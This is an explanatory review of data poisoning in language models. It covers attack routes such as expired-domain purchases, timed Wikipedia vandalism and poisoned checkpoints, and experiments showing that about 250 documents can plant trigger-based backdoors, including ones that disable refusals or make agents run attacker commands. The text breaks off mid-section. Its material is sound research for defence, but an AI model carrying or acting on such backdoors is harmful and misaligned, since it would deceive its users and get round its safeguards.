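# How data poisoning affects the performance, bias, security and privacy of deployed language models

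## What data poisoning is and how it reaches a model in use

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful examples in the data a machine-learning model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case, an attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made the problem bigger because they learn from more text than anyone can check and because so many people rely on their output. An attacker who gets the right examples into that text can make the model less accurate, more partisan, easier to misuse, or more likely to reveal private data.

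### How text becomes weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm processes a vast corpus, mostly from the web, in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Formally, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. Every document adds terms to this sum, whether it is a stranger's blog or an encyclopaedia, and the formula does not distinguish honest documents from hostile ones.

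Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They usually then train it on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Its datasets are small, so a single bad example has far more influence there than in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

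When a company deploys the model, it copies the same weights to all its machines. Users differ only in the text they give the model, such as questions, files and earlier messages. The effects of training on the weights are therefore present in everyone's session, and a page that one person posted can alter the answer another person gets a year later. A deployed model remains exposed to poisoning for as long as its developer keeps updating it on new data.

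### What counts as poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker may be an outsider, a paid annotator, a customer or an employee. They do not choose the rest of the data or change the training code. Their aim can range from making the trained model generally useless to making it give one false answer on one subject.

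The attack most similar to data poisoning is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that a trained model reads while in use. The same hostile web page can serve for either attack, poisoning a model if a developer trains on it or injecting a prompt if an AI agent opens it during a task and obeys it. Prompt injection works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Injected text stops affecting the model once it leaves the model's input, whereas the effects of poisoning stay in the weights until someone trains them out.

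False pages in a search index, or false entries in an assistant's stored memory, also do not change the model's weights. The system retrieves and repeats them until somebody deletes them. Definitions of data poisoning differ on whether to include this kind of tampering. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, includes tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which such systems commonly store documents for lookup. The narrower definition, limited to attacks that change the weights, is better here because the two problems need such different remedies.

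Model poisoning is NIST's term for an attack in which the adversary can edit the model's weights directly. Accidental contamination has no attacker, though the damage may look identical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training. Intent still matters to a defender because an attacker can study the filter and try again.

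### The case of Tay

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot far simpler than today's assistants, is the standard example of poisoning in a deployed system. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, and the company took it down. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016).

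Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world poisoning attack because the bot updated itself in real time from its conversations. Tay fits two parts of the definition well. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", so people were acting on purpose, and the results made their aim plain. The mechanism is less certain. Microsoft also said that the attackers had exploited a "specific vulnerability" but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not explain what it was. Users can get a bot to post slurs by telling it to repeat them, which involves no learning. Tay was probably a case of data poisoning, at least in part, but the public record does not show how much of the abuse resulted from training.

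### How the poison gets in

**Web pages.** Anyone can publish a web page, and developers collect billions of them. Getting chosen material into a particular training set is harder, but for years researchers assumed an attacker could do it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it.

An attacker can poison datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, because each user has to download the content separately. When a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. For each of ten image datasets, most of them with captions, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the data for no more than $60 a year. Researchers bought some of the expired domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads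 that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million, enough to make the resulting model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other opening is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when they are taken. The snapshots covered articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to be captured before they were reverted. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they examined. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that account bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below those figures. Wikipedia was also only 1.5% of the Pile, a public training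 corpus, so even the full 6.5% of English articles would have made up roughly 0.1% of that text.

These findings are now partly out of date. A search for signs that anyone had used the domain trick found one repurchased domain, which was serving advertisements. Maintainers of six datasets began to publish cryptographic fingerprints of the original files, so that a downloader can discard anything that has changed. This check would discard most of one older collection, in which 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online but only 1.1 million still matched. An open crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against, so it can still be poisoned. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes one attempt, a campaign called Poison Fountain that asks site owners to feed AI companies' crawlers a stream of subtly broken code. Its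 organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore could not tell how many sites would join or whether the companies would filter the material out.

**Crowdsourced examples.** Developers collect fine-tuning examples and preference judgements from many people. A dishonest contributor is in a stronger position than a web publisher, because they can write both the question and the answer that the model should imitate, or decide which of two answers counts as better. Vassilev and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which poisoned preference data trained a model to comply with any request it would otherwise refuse if the prompt included a particular phrase. Such experiments assume that the attacker is already a contributor. How hard it is to become one depends on the developer's vetting.

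**Conversations and ratings.** Some services keep users' messages and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and later train on them. Users control their own messages and ratings, but they can only steer the model's replies, and the developer chooses which conversations to keep. Apart from Tay, the recorded real incidents involve other kinds of software. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned, and somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. Both systems learned continuously from incoming data, as a chatbot does if its developer trains it on users' conversations.

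**Fine-tuning services.** Several providers let customers upload examples and receive a customised version of a model. In the survey by Li and colleagues, this is the most restricted of four attacker positions because the customer can only submit data and observe the output. The other three involve tampering with a fine-tuning dataset, editing the weights, or distributing add-on files. The customer may be the attacker, removing the model's refusals in order to misuse it, or the victim, having uploaded a dataset that someone else had poisoned. The custom version normally has its own weights, so poisoning it harms the people who use that version but doesn't change the model that the provider's other customers use.

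**Downloaded base models.** Many organisations build on a model that a stranger has published. If that stranger is an attacker, they did the training themselves and could poison as much of the data as they liked. NIST classes this as model poisoning, but where the attacker got the effect by training on planted examples, the mechanism is the one described above, one step earlier in the supply chain. According to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a freely downloadable model in about an hour for less than $100. The attacker must still persuade people to install the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to produce a coding agent that runs an attacker's commands on its user's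 computer.

### What an attacker can damage

Computer security traditionally sorts harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same categories to AI, replacing confidentiality with "privacy", and add misuse enablement for generative models, which covers attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on a system. The four targets of poisoning do not correspond one to one with these categories.

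*Accuracy* is how often the model's answers are correct. An attack that lowers accuracy on every topic counts as a loss of availability, because legitimate users can no longer depend on the service. An attack that falsifies answers about a single medicine is a loss of integrity, because the service still runs but produces what the attacker wants.

*Even-handedness* means that the model treats political positions and groups of people by the same standards. NIST has no separate category for it, but slanted answers fit under integrity if the slant serves the attacker. OWASP explicitly lists bias among the results of poisoning.

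*Safeguards* are the trained refusals, resistance to planted instructions, and surrounding filters that keep a model from causing harm. Poisoning that weakens refusals counts as misuse enablement. If the same attack makes an agent carry out a stranger's commands, it also counts as a loss of integrity for the user.

*Confidentiality* concerns the records in the training data. Planted examples can make a model more likely to reproduce other people's records, or make it easier to work out whose records the model learned from. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that confidentiality is hard to defend even without poisoning, because the more a model hides what it learned, the less useful it is. They would keep private data out of training, or give access to the resulting model only to people entitled to see the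 data.

OWASP classes all poisoning as an attack on integrity because every variety begins with tampering, though this describes the attacker's method better than the victim's loss. Practitioners rank other dangers as more pressing. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth in OWASP's 2025 list to fifth in the 2026 edition, while prompt injection remained first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

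### Always-on effects, backdoors and the numbers that describe them

Some poisoning changes how a model behaves for everybody, all the time. Poison Fountain, for example, aims to make a model write worse code for all its users. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be an odd word, but Li and colleagues also describe triggers that consist of a topic, a language or a long passage of text, and they prefer to think of triggers as conditions that an input can meet. A backdoor suits an attacker who can later supply the trigger or who expects victims to supply it unknowingly.

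Broad and targeted poisoning differ most in how easily they are detected. Broad damage shows up in the accuracy tests that developers already run. A backdoored model can pass those tests because the testers don't know the trigger. Poisoning that makes a model give false answers about one obscure subject needs no trigger, but it is nearly as hard to detect. If 20 questions in a test of 10,000 concern a certain drug and the model gets all 20 wrong, its score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points.

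One standard figure for describing such attacks is the *poisoning rate*, the poisoned share of the data at a given stage of training. It was 0.1% in a study by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, described in 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The team pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on text that included disguised malicious instructions, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. At that rate, a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would contain 11 billion poisoned tokens, and a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples would contain ten poisoned examples. Absolute counts therefore matter too, and Anand (2026) reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large model.

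The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker planted. For the largest model it was 92.7%, but the team ran each triggered test 32 times and counted a success if the planted command appeared even once. If every run had the same independent chance p of producing the command, the reported rate would be 1 − (1 − p)³², so a p of about 8% would give 92.7%. The true single-run rate may be much higher, but it can't be determined from the published figure. Always-on effects have to be measured against a similar model trained without the poison, because clean models also make mistakes and have biases.

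*Clean accuracy* is how well the poisoned model does on ordinary inputs unrelated to the attack. The Berkeley team measured something close to it, how often the planted command appeared in response to ordinary requests, and recorded 0.0%. A developer who tested the agent on everyday work would therefore have found no sign of the backdoor.

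## How much poisoned data is needed and whether its effect lasts

Training corpora keep growing, which makes poisoning harder if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the corpus, because they must plant more poisoned text as developers add clean text. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, growth makes poisoning easier, because a larger corpus takes in more of the web and offers more places to plant them.

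Until 2025, researchers running pretraining experiments generally assumed that an attacker would poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. On this assumption, the largest models seemed the hardest to attack because they are typically trained on the most data.

### Testing a fixed number of documents

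In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given computing budget, so larger models saw proportionally more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. This made 24 combinations, each trained three times with different random seeds.

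The poison planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This attack is crude, but researchers can measure its effect directly in a freshly pretrained model. To measure a backdoor that switches off refusals, they would have to wait until post-training, when the model learns to refuse.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect using perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)), the exponential of the average per-token loss that pretraining lowers. If a model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by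 more than 50, since the text was by then visibly degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. This was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about 1/600 of what an attacker would have needed to poison 0.1% of them. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The backdoor was no weaker in the largest model than in the smallest, even though the poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower.

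If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In charts from Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the smallest model's final rise in perplexity was about 240 with 250 poisoned documents, compared with 400 or more for the other sizes. With 500 documents, the final rise was between roughly 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

In the same charts, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that 100 were too few because those runs ended just short of that point. The often-quoted 250 is the smallest of the three tested numbers that worked. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum for this backdoor may be lower.

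### A second behaviour, and fine-tuning

To check that the result was not limited to backdoors that produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining from a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved during its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many poisoned examples a batch contained and how often such batches appeared. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the rate.

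The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they were packed densely into batches, making up as much as half of a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive weight updates to form, and a dense batch uses many examples on a single update. Poisoned examples scattered across a web corpus would rarely be that dense.

They also took copies of Pythia from early, middle and late in training and fed each one batches containing only poisoned examples. Four batches were enough to poison the model, however much clean text it had already seen. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250, though filling whole batches with poison is an inefficient method. The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only for a given behaviour and a given way of delivering the poison.

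For fine-tuning, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Each poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, and this kept its ordinary behaviour safe. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made very little difference. The formula they fitted to the results was

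attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−q), with q = 0.86^β,

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, q shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. Solving for β shows how little dilution helps: if the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range of data equally well.

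They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which the developer chooses and which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered more than this hundredfold increase in clean data. In the smallest dataset, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

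### Why the count matters, and when it changes

These results likely arise because training lowers a loss summed over all training documents. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so only the poisoned ones contribute terms that determine what should follow it. Even a billion more clean pages would add almost no text that contradicts the poisoned examples. This explanation also suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed should depend on how hard the behavior is to learn, and later experiments support this.

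*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model's refusals during fine-tuning by poisoning only 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%), which brought attack success above 90%. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent call software tools without its user's knowledge, needed roughly ten times as many poisoned examples. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, used between 25 and 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 reached 90% success, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000.

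*SilentCall* also supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, since grouping the runs by share showed no steady trend. But its clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, a factor of four, so it is a much weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiments.

Poisoning during pretraining can require well over 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the study of the command-line agents described earlier, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had no successes with 250 documents at any size they tried.

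The poisoned share of the training data matters when an attack has no trigger and aims to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared poisoned models with matched clean ones on clean text. The proportional rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Poisoned and clean text push the same predictions in different directions, so adding clean text dilutes the poison. An attacker who wants to degrade a large model in general therefore has to supply a lot of poisoned data.

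### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can sometimes help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that formed only after they added clean examples to the poisoned data.

In their main experiment, the researchers used subliminal learning, a known effect in which a model picks up a trait from another copy's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and to none that didn't.

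Extra training time does not explain the change. The same number of training steps on the poison alone produced no German, and twenty times as much poison without clean data produced at most 4%. The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can link German to either. The clean lists pair the task with other users and contain no German, which makes the name the better predictor.

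Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 0.06 however much clean data there is. The experiment had a similar floor: Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples.

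The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, including in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it is not limited to number lists. But it does depend on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. They did not test pretraining, and in their fine-tuning runs extra clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Poison in a web-scale corpus is usually sparser than that, so the finding matters most for fine-tuning. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data of the same kind.

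### Getting the documents into the corpus

The figure of 250 doesn't measure how many documents an attacker must publish for 250 to reach the model. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data the main obstacle for attackers. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one page could simply make that page longer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely poisoned comments on other people's websites are to enter a training corpus. Of about 182,000 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into saved copies, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of an open training corpus. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about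 0.13% per page tried, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

The true number could be higher. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate leaves out defences against automated posting that can't be seen in a saved page. Their comments were also short, averaging under 40 words, while the documents in the 72-model experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Even if 250 comments got through, they would contain far less poisoned data than 250 of those documents.

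Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish attack, the one known to work with 250 documents, is therefore one of the easiest to remove from a corpus.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had already studied this question with more poisoned data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation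 (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model.

The attacks had four aims, which roughly match the four targets of poisoning, namely performance, bias, security and privacy. Making a model produce gibberish reduces its accuracy, and shifting its beliefs makes it less even-handed. Making it stop refusing requests defeats its safeguards. Making it leak its prompt breaches confidentiality, though the leaked text is the model's current input and not its training data.

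The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. After both stages, some models still answered every prompt that contained the trigger with gibberish, and behaved normally without it. The prompt-leaking backdoor survived too. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models of every size except the smallest repeated more of their prompts than clean models did.

Zhang and colleagues used poisoned data without a trigger to plant 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors, such as the wrong answer about which of two mountains is taller. After post-training, the models still favored the planted answers more often than clean models did on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

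The attack on refusals failed. With the trigger, poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. Post-training explains little of this, because the models had never reliably learned the behaviour. It requires a coherent answer to a harmful request, and they tended to produce nonsense instead. More capable models might learn it, so this result is weak evidence that refusals are safe from poisoned pretraining data.

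Zhang and colleagues also lowered the share of poisoned data in the gibberish attack in steps from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (a million tokens) and above. The 72-model study found that 420,000 tokens were enough, so the two findings are fairly close, differing by a factor of only about two and a half.

Other experiments show backdoors fading:

- **More pretraining.** Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, and attack success declined slowly. The speed depended on how they had originally spaced the poison, but three settings were too few to reveal a pattern. In one run, the model had at first also reacted to phrases resembling the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped these false alarms while the backdoor itself lingered, which would make early poisoning harder to notice.
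- **More fine-tuning.** When the Llama model saw all its poison first, 100,000 clean examples brought attack success close to zero.
- **Agent training.** *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started from backdoors that worked 100% of the time. After clean fine-tuning, the rate was 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.
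- **Preference training.** In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO deactivated the backdoor that fine-tuning had planted in the model's refusals.

DPO left the gibberish backdoor intact but deactivated the one that altered refusals. One plausible explanation is that the clean preference data consisted of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers, so it trained the same behaviour that the refusal backdoor had changed. Training on ordinary conversations, by contrast, has little effect on how a model responds to a phrase that never appears in them.

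A further test by Souly and colleagues fits this account. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, and similar training cut it to nearly zero in Pythia. But they knew the planted behaviour was answering in German, so they could choose examples that countered it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't do this, and has to hope that broad post-training covers it.

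### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Three claims about scale are easy to confuse: that an attacker needs to poison a constant share of the data, that they need a constant number of poisoned documents, and that larger models are more susceptible, meaning the same poisoned dataset affects them more strongly. Pretraining experiments support different claims because they hold different things fixed.

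| Experiment | Fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, main runs | Number of poisoned documents | Model size and clean text together | 250 documents worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, half and double corpora | Number of poisoned documents and model size | Clean text | Gibberish began after a similar number of documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clean text and poison | Model size | Larger models leaked prompts more; no clear pattern for the other aims |
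| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Clean text and poison | Model size | Attack success rose with size |
| Graf and colleagues | Poisoning rate | Model size and all training text together | After instruction tuning, larger models kept less of the effect |

Experiments on backdoors assumed, rather than found, that an attacker must poison a constant share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same amount of poison, and their results can't show which of the two matters. The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from the experiments that halved and doubled the corpus, because only the amount of clean text changed.

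Larger models can be more susceptible to poisoning even if the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes. Souly and colleagues suggest that the two findings may be connected. Extra clean text might dilute the poison slightly, but larger models might also learn from fewer examples, so the effects could cancel out. They cite a scaling study of 24 models that found larger ones more susceptible. However, their own experiments with half and double the training data showed little dilution for greater susceptibility to offset, so both effects appear to be small, at least for the gibberish backdoor.

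Results for other behaviours are less consistent. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Before instruction tuning, the poison shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. The same clean instruction tuning then removed more of the bias from larger models, reducing the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

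The agent experiments also provide some evidence against the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models and training sets grow. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, Hu and colleagues recorded a 20.8% attack success rate in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in one with 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs, so the difference justifies repeating the test but doesn't refute the claim.

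The largest corpus in any of these experiments contained 260 billion tokens. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the text, roughly a fortieth of the smallest share that has worked so far.

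## Lower accuracy, overall and on rare cases

The gibberish backdoor ruins a model's accuracy, but only on inputs that contain the trigger. Poisoning can also make a model slightly worse at everything, so all its users get buggier code and more factual errors. Or it can make the model wrong about one subject, such as a particular medicine, for anyone who asks. Researchers call a subset of inputs like this a slice when they measure the model's accuracy on it separately. An attacker who targets a slice doesn't need anyone to supply a trigger, because patients and doctors will ask about the medicine anyway.

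### Why obscure subjects are exposed

In a hypothetical example, an attacker gets one million tokens of false claims about one drug into a training corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.001%. If the corpus contains only four million clean tokens about the drug, the false claims make up 20% of the text on that subject. On a subject with 400 million clean tokens, the same number of poisoned tokens would make up only about 0.25%.

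With p poisoned and h honest tokens on a subject, the local share of poison is

s = p / (p + h).

Pretraining moves a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose one in five of the passages stating a drug's maximum dose gives the same false figure, and nothing else in the passages distinguishes the false ones from the true ones. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the false figure a probability of 20%.

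How often a user sees that figure depends on how the system picks its tokens. A system that always picks the most probable token won't show it until s passes one half, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will show it 20% of the time. Many systems sample at a "temperature" T below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.7, the 20% falls to about 12%.

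Of four million unpoisoned tokens about a drug, perhaps only a few thousand concern its use in pregnancy, so an attacker who writes only about that use has far less text to compete with. But models predict from context and can learn to associate a claim with a certain kind of page, so false articles that look like journal papers may mostly affect text that looks like a journal paper.

Solving the formula for p gives p = h × s / (1 − s). For a given local share, the amount of poison needed is proportional to the amount of honest text on the subject, regardless of the size of the whole corpus. Attacks on a slice therefore fall between backdoors, where h is close to zero, and attacks that cause a general decline, where h is effectively the rest of the corpus. A corpus ten times larger with the same mix of subjects contains ten times as much honest text about the drug, so the attacker needs ten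 times as much poison, which is still very little if the drug is obscure.

### How averages hide the damage

A model's accuracy on a test is the weighted average of its accuracy on each part of the test. If a part makes up a fraction w of the test and accuracy on it falls by d points, overall accuracy falls by w × d points. For example, if a model scores 90% overall and its accuracy on 1% of the questions drops from 90% to 40%, its overall score falls by half a point, to 89.5%. People who ask about the affected subject, however, now get a wrong answer 60% of the time instead of 10%.

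A fall of half a point could also be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n questions is √(A(1 − A)/n), or 0.3 points for a 90% score on 10,000 questions. The difference between two such scores from separate sets of questions has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a fall of 0.5 points would not be convincing evidence of a real decline. Many benchmarks are much smaller. MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions that researchers often use to test language models, has 1,273 English test questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. A score of 80% on it has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

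Twenty questions about the drug would be enough to reveal the poisoning. The clean model would get about 18 right and the poisoned one about 8, and a clean model would almost never score that low by chance. But a developer would have to think of testing that drug, among thousands of others. If a general benchmark has no questions about it, the poisoning won't change the score.

### Early attacks on groups and phrases

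In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or film reviews into categories. They chose a group of similar inputs, either by known attributes or with a clustering algorithm, and added wrongly labelled examples resembling that group to the training data. The classifier then misjudged unaltered members of the group.

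Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can stop such an attack. Intuitively, the attacker only has to outnumber the clean examples in a small group. If a dataset of n examples is divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k members, which is 100 for 50,000 examples and 500 groups. If the classifier's predictions for each group depend mainly on the training examples from that group, slightly more than 100 poisoned examples are enough to change its predictions for the smallest one. Filtering out unusual examples does not solve the problem, because the clean examples in a small group are unusual too.

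Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) applied a related attack to language models in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, they made models produce degenerate output whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the input, across hundreds of tasks that the poisoned examples had not covered. If the phrase were a politician's name, asking the model to summarise or translate an article about that politician would trigger the failure. This kind of attack is a backdoor, but users experience it as a loss of accuracy on one subject.

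### False medical articles in a training corpus

The most cited evidence that poisoning can corrupt a language model's knowledge comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training corpus. They class seven of its 22 subsets, including a general web crawl and video subtitles, as vulnerable because anyone can add to them without strict review (see the paper's supplement). Most mentions of medical terms in the Pile come from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, which they class as stable, but a significant number come from the web crawl.

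The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. For each field, the researchers attacked ten topics with 50,000 false articles and kept the other ten for comparison.

The researchers trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. Each poisoned model had one of the three fields attacked at a rate of either 0.5% or 1%. These rates were shares of all the training tokens. TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on a topic, which would mean far less false text. At 1%, each of the false articles, which averaged 600 tokens, would have appeared about ten times during training. The attacked topics may well have had more false text than honest.

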